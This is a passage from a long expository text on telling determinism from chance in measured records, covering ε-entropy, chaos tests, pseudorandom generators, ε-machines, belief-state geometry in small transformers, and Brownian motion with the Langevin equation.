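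They therefore propose classifying the record at each scale without deciding what kind of system produced it. A record looks deterministic over a range of scales if h(ε) stays constant there, and random if h(ε) grows like log(1/ε).

One of their examples compares two processes. In the first, which is chaotic, a number moves along a line under a rule that multiplies small differences by 2.4 at each step. The second replaces the rule's steep lines with 10,000 short pieces of slope 0.9, which shrink small differences, and adds a random kick of up to 10^−4 at each step. The pieces are arranged like the treads of a staircase, so the rule still climbs with a slope of 2.4 over distances much longer than one tread. Differences between 10^−4 and 1 grow at the same rate in both processes, and above 1 both spread out like a random walk. The processes differ only below 10^−4, so someone whose instrument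 cannot resolve such small differences cannot tell which one is running.

A record can also mislead if the delay vectors are too short. Cencini and colleagues added 10,000 regular oscillations to imitate Brownian motion, the jittery path of a small particle in a liquid. The sum is deterministic and not chaotic, so its Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is zero. But its ε-entropy, estimated from 100,000 readings with delay vectors of length 50, was very similar to that of simulated Brownian motion. Recognising the determinism would take vectors with more than 10,000 entries.

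In 1998, Gaspard and colleagues measured 150,000 positions of a real Brownian particle, found that h(ε) was proportional to 1/ε², and concluded that the motion of the molecules is chaotic. Their conclusion depends on assuming that the system is deterministic, because a random walk gives the same relationship. A deterministic system without chaos could also produce it. Cohen and colleagues estimated that ruling out one such system, in which the particle bounces off fixed square obstacles, would take at least 10^34 readings.

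### Tests for chaos against noise

In the 1980s many researchers estimated the dimension of an attractor from a measured record and took a finite value as a sign of determinism. Osborne and Provenzale showed in 1989 that some random signals also give finite values. The estimates also need long records. One rule cited by Cecconi and colleagues requires 42^D readings for an attractor of dimension D, which is about 5.5 billion readings for six dimensions.

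Surrogate-data tests compare the record with randomised copies of itself. To make each copy, the analyst splits the record into regular oscillations of different frequencies, keeps their sizes, shifts each by a random amount, and adds them up. The copy has the same linear correlations over time as the original, but any further structure is gone. The analyst then forecasts the record and the copies, each from its own similar past states. If the errors are much larger on the copies, the record contains structure that a linear random process with those correlations would not produce.

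Popovich computed the ratio of the two errors for several records and required it to exceed 2. The ratio was about 17 for the Lorenz equations and close to 1 for two kinds of noise. It was 3.9 for a record of 10,093 readings from a laser that physicists already considered chaotic. For the monthly sunspot numbers it was only 1.2, although a simple estimate put their dimension at 2.26. Results like that estimate once led researchers to claim low-dimensional chaos in the Sun.

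A high ratio rules out only the linear random process, because a nonlinear rule with a random disturbance at each step can also produce one. A low ratio is hard to interpret when the record is strongly periodic, because the copies keep the periodicity and are nearly as easy to forecast as the original. Popovich mentions this weakness, which affects his own example because sunspot numbers follow a cycle of about 11 years. The ratio of 1.2 undermines the claim of chaos but does not show that sunspots are random.

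Permutation entropy, which Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced in 2002, uses only the order of neighbouring readings. Three successive values can occur in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling. The analyst counts how often each order occurs, computes the entropy of these frequencies, and divides by its largest possible value, log₂ 6. The score for a long record of independent random numbers is 1, because all six orders are equally common. The logistic map never produces three steadily falling values, so its score is lower.

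But a low score does not show that a record is deterministic. For the doubling map, the six orders have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12, which give a score of 0.951. A random walk with symmetric steps scores almost the same, 0.967, because it also makes steady rises and falls more common. Longer windows reveal more structure but need much more data. Seven values can occur in 5,040 orders, and a record of 1,000 readings contains only 994 windows of seven, so at least 4,046 orders must be missing even if the record is pure noise.

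### Pseudorandom numbers

Computer simulations often need random numbers and usually get them from a deterministic rule. A common type of generator multiplies a whole number z by a constant N₁, keeps the remainder after division by N₂ as the new z, and outputs z/N₂. With N₁ = 2, this is the doubling map started from a fraction. In their 2003 review, Cecconi and colleagues use such generators to show how the same sequence can look random at one resolution and deterministic at another.

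In one example, N₁ = 107 and N₂ = 31,771. When each output is plotted against the one before it, the points lie on 107 steep parallel lines. Cells wider than 1/107 are too wide to separate the lines, so with cells of width 0.1 each output appears to carry about 3.3 bits, as an independent random number would. With cells of width 0.001, it carries only about 6.7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 107, compared with about 10 for independent numbers. Anyone who knows the two constants and sees one exact output can calculate all the others.

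Cryptographers need generators whose output stays unpredictable even to someone who knows the program. They require that no feasible test can tell the output from coin tosses. This also rules out feasible prediction, because a predictor could be used as such a test. If a fast program could predict the next bit correctly 60% of the time, anyone could run it on 1,000 bits and count the correct predictions. The count would be about 600 for the generator, but for coin tosses it would exceed 550 less than once in a thousand trials.

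Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that such pseudorandom generators can be built from any one-way function. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no feasible method can invert it on more than a negligible share of inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

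Suppose a generator turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. If the program takes 10,000 bits to write down, the program and seed together describe the record in about 1% of its length. The seed is the only source of chance, so the record has at most 256 bits of entropy, less than 0.0003 per output bit. Someone with unlimited computing power could find the seed from the first few hundred bits and almost certainly predict the rest, but a forecaster with a real computer could do no better than guess.

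A compressible record can therefore be unpredictable in practice. Predictability does imply compressibility, since a program that correctly predicts 60% of the bits in a long record can be used to shorten it, as in the argument about the doubling map. Time-bounded entropy measures the information that remains unpredictable to an observer limited to a fixed amount of computation. By that measure, the million bits are almost entirely random.

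The tests for chaos in the previous section all run in feasible time. So if one-way functions exist, none of these tests can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom number generator from noise, even though the generator follows a short, deterministic rule.

### What a record can settle

To find out which of two models predicts better at a given resolution, a forecaster can fit both to one part of the record and compare their forecasts on the rest. If they do equally well, the shorter one is preferable. At resolutions coarser than 10^−4, the chaotic rule with slope 2.4 forecasts as well as the staircase with random kicks, and it doesn't need a list of 10,000 pieces. A random walk with one parameter, its rate of spreading, is enough for someone who only wants to know how far the number is likely to travel over a long time.

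The best number of variables also depends on the resolution. Cencini and colleagues describe a chain of chaotic maps in which each map weakly affects the one before it. If the coupling strength is 0.01, someone who measures the first map to within 1% can treat it as a system with one variable. Each hundredfold improvement in precision reveals one more variable, until the whole chain is visible. At any of these resolutions, a model with few variables and some added noise can imitate the first map.

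A record cannot establish whether the world is deterministic. Any model with random kicks has a deterministic counterpart in which a good pseudorandom generator supplies the kicks. If one-way functions exist, no feasible test of the output could distinguish the two. Conversely, someone can add random kicks to a deterministic model that are too small to affect the record at the instruments' resolution. Cencini and colleagues call the choice between determinism and chance a metaphysical question, and their classification by scale does not require an answer. Physicists regard radioactive decay as random because quantum theory describes it that way and succeeds in many other experiments, and a list of decay times alone could not establish this.

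## Processes with hidden states: the smallest optimal predictor, and whether networks learn it

A forecaster can look for the smallest model that predicts a record as well as any model could, even without knowing whether the record comes from chance or from a fixed rule. Computational mechanics, a theory James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, identifies this model exactly for records made of separate symbols, such as zeros and ones. The theory starts from the probabilities of what comes next and assumes nothing about the mechanism behind them.

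### Causal states

One simple process never produces two zeros in a row and otherwise picks each symbol by tossing a fair coin. A typical stretch is 1101011101. If the last symbol was 0, the next is certain to be 1. If it was 1, both symbols are equally likely. Once the last symbol is known, earlier ones don't help predict any future symbol, so a forecaster can forget them.

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, puts this as a rule: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." The process without double zeros has two causal states, A for pasts that end in 1 and B for pasts that end in 0. The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them:

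- from A, emit 1 with probability 1/2 and stay in A;
- from A, emit 0 with probability 1/2 and go to B;
- from B, emit 1 with certainty and go to A.

The process enters B after half of its visits to A and always leaves again after one step. It therefore spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. The next symbol carries one bit of new information in A and none in B, so the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states themselves, or the average amount of memory it takes to keep track of the current one:

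C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

A sender who uses the two states can transmit 1,000 symbols in about 667 bits, while a sender who knows only that two-thirds of the symbols are ones needs about 918.

### Randomness and structure

A fair coin has an entropy rate of one bit per toss, the highest possible for two symbols. Its ε-machine has a single state, because past tosses don't change the odds of the next one, so its statistical complexity is zero. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, but its statistical complexity is one bit, because the forecaster has to remember which symbol came last. A sequence that repeats every p symbols is also perfectly predictable, but predicting it takes log₂ p bits of memory, which is ten bits for a period of 1,024.

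In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) treat randomness and structure as separate quantities. Kolmogorov complexity cannot separate them because it is highest for coin tosses, which have no structure. If we record only whether each iterate of the doubling map falls in the left or right half of the interval, the resulting sequence has the same ε-machine as a fair coin.

The memory a process needs can also be larger than its excess entropy, the number of bits that the past and future of its record share. For the process without double zeros, the excess entropy is 0.252 bits, about a quarter of the statistical complexity. If the next symbol is 1, for example, even an observer who sees the whole future cannot tell whether the process was in A or B, because either way it is in A immediately after that 1 and the later symbols have the same probabilities.

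Statistical complexity measures the memory a model needs, but not the model's length or the time it takes to use. Suppose a pseudorandom generator has 2^256 equally likely internal states, each followed by a different endless output. Its entropy rate is zero and its statistical complexity is 256 bits. A computer can store the generator's state in 32 bytes but, if the generator is a good one, cannot feasibly work out that state from the output.

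### Why no smaller model predicts as well

Any other model that predicts from the past also sorts pasts into states. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no such model predicts better than the causal states do. A model's state depends only on the past, so it cannot contain more information about the future than the whole past does. The causal state, by definition, contains all of that information.

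They also proved that any model that predicts as well as the ε-machine needs at least as much memory. Suppose a model for the process without double zeros put pasts from A and B into one state. In that state, the next symbol would be 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, compared with an average of 0.667 when A and B are separate. Mixing pasts with different futures always adds uncertainty, so every state of an equally good model must lie within a single causal state, apart from pasts that have probability zero. The model's state therefore determines the causal state, which means the causal state cannot have higher entropy. For example, a model that remembers the last two symbols has three equally common states, 01, 11 and 10. It predicts no better than the ε-machine but uses 1.585 bits of memory.

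If another model predicts as well as the causal states and needs exactly as much memory, its states match the causal states one to one, so the two models differ only in the names of their states. The ε-machine is therefore the unique smallest optimal predictor.

The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, because two pasts that give the same probability to every possible future still do so after the same symbol is added to both. A forecaster can therefore update the state with each new symbol without going back to the earlier record.

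These results apply to predicting futures of every length. A forecaster with a smaller task can sometimes use a smaller model, but that model soon stops being adequate. In a sequence that repeats 001, two of the three phases are followed by 0. Someone who wants only the next symbol could merge those two phases and save 0.67 bits of memory. After seeing the 0, however, they would not know whether another 0 or a 1 comes next. The merged description lacks closure, because its present state predicts its future less well than the full detail would.

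The proofs assume that the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, that these do not change over time, that symbols and time are discrete, and that the record's own past is the only source of information. Shalizi and Crutchfield think many of the results probably carry over to continuous values, though the mathematics is harder, and they think the restriction to discrete time can also be removed.

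### When prediction is harder than generation

A hidden Markov model produces symbols from a state that the observer does not see. For example, a hidden switch with positions A and B and a fair coin are enough to generate a sequence of 0s and 1s. In position A, the process always emits a 1, and the switch then moves to B half the time. In position B, the process either emits a 1 and leaves the switch at B, or emits a 0 and returns it to A, with equal probability.

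Predicting the record takes much more. After a 0, the switch is certainly at A. During the next n ones, it may have moved to B at any of the n steps, or not at all. Each of these n + 1 possibilities is equally likely, and only one of them leaves the switch at A. The chance that it is at B is therefore n/(n + 1), and the chance that the next symbol is 0 is half of that:

0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5, …

These numbers approach 1/2 but never repeat, so each count of ones since the last 0 is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. The statistical complexity is still finite, at 2.71 bits, because long runs of ones are rare. However, storing the state of the switch itself takes only one bit.

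The extra states arise because the record does not distinguish the 1 that accompanies a move to B from other 1s. If it did, an observer would always know the position of the switch, and two causal states would be enough. Leaving detail out of a record can therefore make the smallest optimal model larger.

A forecaster who has to estimate the probabilities from data cannot find most of these states. For example, the chance of a 0 is 41.7% after five ones and 42.9% after six, and the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 400,000 symbols.

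Crutchfield says that causal-state splitting, a method for building ε-machines from data, often produces more and more states as the record grows. Another method leaves "dangling" states, which have no consistent transitions, when data are scarce. He recommends Bayesian structural inference, which starts from a list of candidate machines and calculates each one's probability given the record. He reports that it works well even for very small data sets. Its success depends on the list containing a machine close enough to the real process.

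### Choosing a smaller, less accurate model

A forecaster can usually do without most of the hidden switch's causal states. Suppose a model counts the 1s since the last 0, up to some maximum. The table shows, for each maximum, how much memory the model needs and how much uncertainty remains about each symbol.

| Counts the model keeps apart | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty per symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|
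| None | 0 | 0.811 |
| 0; 1 or more | 0.811 | 0.689 |
| 0; 1; 2 or more | 1.5 | 0.680 |
| All | 2.71 | 0.678 |

The three-state model comes within 0.3% of the best possible figure. On a record of 1,000 symbols, it saves about 9 bits over the two-state model. This is more than the 5 bits needed to state its extra probability, so the three-state model is better under the minimum description length principle. Adding all the remaining states would save only about 2 more bits.

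Predictive rate-distortion theory makes this kind of choice systematic. Susanne Still, Crutchfield and Christopher Ellison applied it to causal states in 2010. The method looks for a set of states R that minimises

I(past; R) + β [I(past; future) − I(R; future)].

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The first term is the memory the states use, the bracket is the information they lose about the future, and β is the weight on each lost bit. If β is very large, the best states are the causal states. As β falls, the method merges states, starting with those whose futures differ least. It can also assign a past to several states with different probabilities, which the models in the table cannot do.

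In 2014, David Wolpert and colleagues proposed a method called state space compression. The user chooses a quantity to predict, and the method selects the compressed description that minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction error and the computation needed to make the prediction. Crutchfield and colleagues replied that computational mechanics already finds the smallest optimal predictor, and that rate-distortion theory already provides systematic approximations to it.

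Their reply is right if only memory and lost information matter. But neither of the older methods takes running time into account. A method that penalizes only memory would select the pseudorandom generator's 32-byte causal state as an excellent model, but adding a penalty for computation would rule it out. The disadvantage of state space compression is that the user has to set the weights, and different weights can select different models. In the table, for example, going from two states to three is worthwhile only if saving one bit of uncertainty per symbol is worth about 80 bits of memory.

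### Belief states inside transformers

Another way to obtain a predictor is to train a neural network. Large language models are transformers, networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and output a probability for each possible next token. Their designers do not build causal states into them, but such states might form during training. Researchers can test this by training a network on sequences generated by a hidden Markov model they have chosen, because they then know what state an ideal predictor would be in at every step.

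A forecaster who knows the rules of the generator but cannot see its hidden state can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state. For the hidden switch, it is 1/(n + 1) for A and n/(n + 1) for B. Let T(x) be a table of the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one hidden state to another. When x appears, the forecaster multiplies the belief state η by this table and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

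η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Once the forecaster has seen a long enough record, the belief states correspond to the causal states.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together the points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. The network represents each position in the sequence by 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers fitted a linear formula that converts these numbers into the three probabilities, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. The formula also worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested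 it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the formula sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting so many numbers.

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network keeps information it does not need to predict the next symbol. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol, like the two phases of 001 that are followed by 0. The distances between states inside the network matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that affect only later symbols. These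 distinctions were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them.

Transformers cannot update a belief state one symbol at a time, as an ideal forecaster does, because they process all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does on Mess3. Its attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. A symbol's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step back. In one of their networks the factor was 0.55, so going five steps further back reduces the weight to about 5%. The resulting sums form a different fractal from the belief states. The second half of the layer, which works on each position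 separately, then converts each sum into almost the same state as the ideal forecaster's.

Recovering the belief state from a network's activity with a formula does not prove that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether networks use these representations. They trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents, simple random automata that each react to what the other emits. Linear formulas recovered the belief states for both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the part of the network's activity that represents one agent's state with its value from another sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal forecaster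 with the new belief would predict. The network therefore bases its predictions on these representations, although the same intervention failed for some other processes.

The networks also learned a shorter description than the obvious one. With N agents in a ring, each passing its output to the next, a joint table of probabilities for all their hidden states takes 9^N − 1 numbers. Keeping a separate table for each agent takes only 8N numbers in total, or 40 instead of 59,048 for five agents. Ehrlich and colleagues counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the networks' activity. With three to five agents, the count was within one of the number that separate tables would need. The joint table would have needed 124 directions for five agents.

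Hiding one agent's output made prediction harder, as blurring the record does for the hidden switch. In another of their examples, an ideal forecaster needs 8 dimensions when both outputs are visible and about 22 when either one is hidden. The trained networks needed 16 on average with both visible and 27 with one hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

All these experiments used small networks and artificial processes. The processes in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief states for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could represent them only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

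### Street maps and planetary orbits

Other experiments have found networks that predict well without learning a consistent model of the system. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that do not exist, and the directions became much worse when the researchers forced detours. Two routes that have reached the same junction on the way to the same destination are in the same causal state, because the same turns are valid from there on, but the networks did not always treat such routes alike.

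Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a trained network relies on the right state when it learns a new task. They gave the network many small sets of examples in which the answer depends only on the state, then examined its answers for other inputs. For yes-or-no answers, the first score is how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and the second is how often it gives different answers to two inputs in different states. A network that always answers yes scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a good result requires high scores on both.

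In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems not in the training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. It predicted the force poorly. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted these force predictions, and the result did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

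But the network may still have had a compact model of the orbits. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses and predicted their positions very well without any law of force. The simulations left out the pull between planets, so every planet followed an ellipse, and the paths gave no reason to prefer a law of force to Kepler's geometry. The experiment therefore shows that predicting orbits accurately does not require Newton's law, and that further training on a few examples did not supply it. This matters if such a network is to be used for more than it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that scored better on their test also did better when learning new tasks that depend on the state.

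Their results for the board game Othello are harder to reconcile with the work on belief states. When networks trained on sequences of moves learned new tasks, they tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, even if the discs on the board were different. Such positions belong to different causal states, since the legal moves will usually differ later in the game. The network trained on the three-bit process had kept distinctions of this kind. The two findings may still be compatible, because a linear formula can extract any information present in the right form, whereas the test by Vafa and colleagues measures which information a network relies on when learning from only a few examples.

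Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so at first neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. After training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear formula for recovering the coordinates from these lists had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on the distance to the sun, which a network cannot calculate accurately from such poorly encoded positions.

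Using simple waves in place of orbits, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

According to this formula, halving the number of bins cuts the error by about 60%, and doubling the data cuts it by 55%. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, however, the gains from more data slowed markedly, while using only 128 bins greatly improved the map. But wide bins make the predicted positions less precise.

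Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. A network that predicts a long path uses its own earlier predictions as input, and with ordinary numbers the errors build up quickly. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to cope with these errors. With the noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every data set size they tried.

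The model the network learned depended on how much of the planet's path it could use. With a long stretch of past positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only the most recent positions, it represented the gravitational force and used that to calculate the next step. Two successive positions are enough for this calculation because they give the planet's position and velocity, just as two readings of a pendulum give its angle and speed.

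Liu and colleagues knew in advance that Newton's law needs only the current state, so a short window was an obvious choice. A short window would fail for a system whose last few readings do not determine its state. Someone studying an unknown system would have to try several window lengths. Forecasts of a single planet's path could not show which network had found the more general law. Forecasts for two heavy planets could, because the planets pull each other away from Kepler's ellipses, while Newton's law still gives their paths.

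## A particle in water: when microscopic detail drops out

A planet's orbit has a short model partly because few bodies act on the planet, but a microscopic sphere in water also has one, even though countless molecules strike it. The sphere's jitter is called Brownian motion, after the botanist Robert Brown, who studied it in 1827. Li and Raizen (2012), in *Brownian motion at short time scales*, put the number of collisions at about 10^16 a second for a sphere one micrometre across in air, and water is about 800 times denser than air. Nobody could measure the positions and velocities of all those molecules, but the sphere's mass, its friction coefficient and the temperature are enough to predict how far it is likely to travel.

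### The Langevin equation

In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin applied Newton's second law to the sphere and divided the force from the water into two parts:

m dv/dt = −γv + F(t).

Here m is the sphere's mass and v its velocity along one axis. The term −γv is friction. A moving sphere collides with more molecules in front than behind, so on average the collisions slow it down. For a sphere of radius R in a liquid of viscosity η, the friction coefficient γ is 6πηR. F(t) is a random force that averages to zero and represents the irregular part of the same collisions. Its strength depends on the friction and the temperature, because in equilibrium the random force must return, on average, the energy that friction removes.

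*Diffusion Coefficient of a Brownian Particle in Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium* gives Langevin's derivation of how far the sphere travels. He multiplied the equation by the position x and averaged over many spheres. The random force then disappears, because it is equally likely to push left or right wherever the sphere is. The average of mv² equals kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This leaves an equation for z, the rate at which the mean squared displacement grows:

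m dz/dt = −γz + 2kT.

The rate z starts at zero and settles at 2kT/γ within a few multiples of the time m/γ. From then on the mean squared displacement is very nearly 2Dt, where D = kT/(6πηR) is the diffusion constant. Einstein had reached the same result by a different method in 1905, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed it.

For a sphere one micrometre across in water at 25 °C, kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules and the viscosity is 0.00089 pascal-seconds, so the diffusion coefficient D is about 0.5 square micrometres a second. The typical displacement along one axis, √(2Dt), is about 1 micrometre after one second and 10 micrometres after 100 seconds. After one second, about 68% of such spheres will be within a micrometre of where they started along that axis. The model does not predict which way a particular sphere will go, because that would require knowing the state of the water, which the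 model replaces with a random force.

### Fast molecules and a slow sphere

The model works because the molecules move on a much shorter time scale than the sphere. Molecular collisions in water take about 10^−13 seconds. The sphere loses its velocity to friction in about 10^−7 seconds (the time m/γ) and needs about one second to move its own width. So in a nanosecond, the water around the sphere changes thousands of times, but the sphere's velocity changes by only about a tenth of its typical value.

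Eichhorn (2024), in *Derivation of the Langevin Equation from the Microcanonical Ensemble*, used intervals of this intermediate length to derive Langevin's equation from the laws of motion of all the particles. He assumed that the water is always in equilibrium, so it keeps no trace of the sphere's earlier movements. The sphere's momentum then changes by −γv on average per unit of time, and the variance of the change grows in proportion to the length of the interval, as in Langevin's equation. The details of the molecules matter only through the friction coefficient γ, which depends on how strongly their force on the sphere at one moment is correlated with the force a little later.

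At its typical speed of 2 millimetres a second, the sphere travels only about 0.2 nanometres, less than the width of a water molecule, before friction and new collisions change its velocity. An observer with an ordinary microscope therefore sees a jagged path and cannot measure the true speed. Felix Exner tried in 1900 and obtained values almost a thousand times too small. The apparent speed over an interval t is √(2D/t). For the micrometre sphere, this is 2 micrometres a second if the observer records its position every quarter of a second.

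Einstein concluded in 1907 that nobody would be able to measure the velocity of a particle in Brownian motion. Li, Raizen and their colleagues measured it in 2010 using a glass bead three micrometres across, which keeps its velocity in air for about 48 microseconds. *Direct observation of ballistic Brownian motion on a single particle* (Huang, Lukic and colleagues, 2010) reports tracking spheres in water, held in a laser trap, with a time resolution of about 40 nanoseconds. Over the shortest times, the mean squared displacement approached the t² growth of an object moving at constant speed. Over longer times it grew in proportion to t, as Einstein had predicted, until the trap confined the sphere.

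### Whether there are enough variables

In their work on fluctuations, Lars Onsager and Stefan Machlup asked "how do you know you have taken enough variables, for it to be Markovian?" Variables are Markovian if they describe the state completely, so that knowing their past doesn't improve predictions. Chibbaro and Vulpiani, who quote the question, give the example of the Langevin equation, in which position and velocity together are Markovian but position alone is not.

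The missing velocity matters more when the readings are closer together. Under the Langevin equation, the correlation between the sphere's displacement in one 10-nanosecond interval and the next is about 0.94. A forecaster who knows only the present position can use almost none of this correlation. If the readings are a second apart, the correlation falls below one ten-millionth, and the present position alone is enough for the forecast.

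Even position and velocity do not quite give a complete description of a particle's state in a liquid. A moving sphere sets the surrounding liquid in motion, and this flow later pushes on the sphere. Boynewicz, Thumann and Raizen (2026), in *Observation of super-ballistic Brownian motion in liquid*, tested this with a sphere 6.8 micrometres across in acetone. They selected moments when the sphere was almost at rest and measured how far it moved just afterwards. If the force had no memory, the mean squared displacement would at first grow as t³. They found that it grew as t^(5/2), as the theory with fluid memory predicts.

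Eichhorn's derivation leaves out slow flows of this kind, which he says seem to have little practical relevance for the systems people usually describe with Langevin equations. For the micrometre sphere, the standard theory of fluid memory supports this claim at long times. The flow reduces the mean squared displacement by about 2% after a millisecond and by 0.06% after a second, but at a microsecond the plain equation is badly wrong.

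In other systems, memory cannot be ignored even at long times. Chemists often simulate large molecules by treating groups of atoms as single particles. According to *Introducing Memory in Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulations*, many of these models need memory terms to reproduce the full system's movements accurately. Memory can even change the kind of behaviour that occurs, for example when a liquid becomes a glass.

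### Formal conditions for closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define closure in a way that lets a coarse description use its own past, as well as its present, to match the forecasts of the full detail. Suppose X is the detailed process and Z is a coarse process computed from it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

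The left side is the number of bits that the detailed past adds about the coarse future for someone who already knows the coarse past.

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by sorting pasts into causal states according to what they imply for the future of Z. They do this once with the detailed pasts and once with the coarse pasts, and Z is causally closed if the two sets of states match one to one. They proved that informational and causal closure always occur together. The word "causal" is justified only if X includes every relevant variable. Otherwise the states are good predictors, but their predictions may be wrong when an experimenter intervenes in the system.

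Their smallest example has three states, a, b and c. The coarse description merges a and b, so it records only whether the system is in c. It is closed if the chance of moving to c is the same from a as from b. If both chances are 20%, distinguishing a from b doesn't improve forecasts of whether the system will be in c, however the system moves between a and b. If the chances are 10% from a and 50% from b, distinguishing them does improve those forecasts.

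A coarse record can have a very short model without being closed. In another of their examples, states 1 and 3 are each followed by 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 by 3 or 4. The coarse description writes A for 1 or 2 and B for 3 or 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of letters is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. A forecaster with only the letters would attribute the sequence to chance, but anyone who sees the detailed state knows the next letter for certain, because 1 and 3 always lead to A and 2 and 4 always lead to B.

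In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, closure reduces the number of states. The gas has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are where. With 40 molecules, 41 possible counts replace about 10^12 arrangements.

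A closed description can still be useless. More detail would not improve predictions of a label that never changes, which is already perfectly predictable, or of one that records only independent noise. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is difficult to apply to measurements from large systems, because estimating the causal states takes so much data. In practice, physicists usually know that a coarse description is closed because they understand the mechanism, as with the interchangeable molecules of the Ehrenfest gas.

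### Adding up many small steps

Physicists use renormalisation to explain why the same equation works for spheres in water, acetone and air, which closure does not explain. Renormalisation is a method for working out which features of a system remain at larger and larger scales. Its simplest form is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent steps approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, whatever the distribution of a single step, provided that its variance is finite. The sphere's displacement in one second is the sum of a thousand nearly independent one-millisecond displacements.

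Suppose someone adds the steps of a random walk in pairs, divides each sum by √2, and keeps repeating this with the results. The division keeps the variance the same. In each round, skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, shrinks by a factor of √2, and excess kurtosis, which is positive when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, halves. After 20 rounds, each result combines about a million of the original steps.

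For example, each step of a walk might go two places to the right with probability 1/3 or one place to the left with probability 2/3. The step has mean zero, variance 2 and skewness 0.71. After 20 rounds the skewness is 0.0007, and the distribution is almost the same as for any other walk with mean zero and variance 2. But if the walk had a small average drift, the drift would grow by a factor of √2 each round and eventually dominate. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this operation and irrelevant if it shrinks.

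The general method also applies to parts that interact. The physicist replaces small blocks of the system with single variables, rescales the distances, works out the rule the new variables follow, and repeats. Two systems that differ only in irrelevant quantities have the same large-scale behaviour, which is called universality.

### Parameters that stop mattering

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. State-space compression is coarse-graining, such as counting the molecules in the Ehrenfest gas. Parameter-space compression means the large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the numbers in the detailed law. The model of the micrometre sphere uses both, since it leaves out the molecules' positions and summarises their properties in the viscosity.

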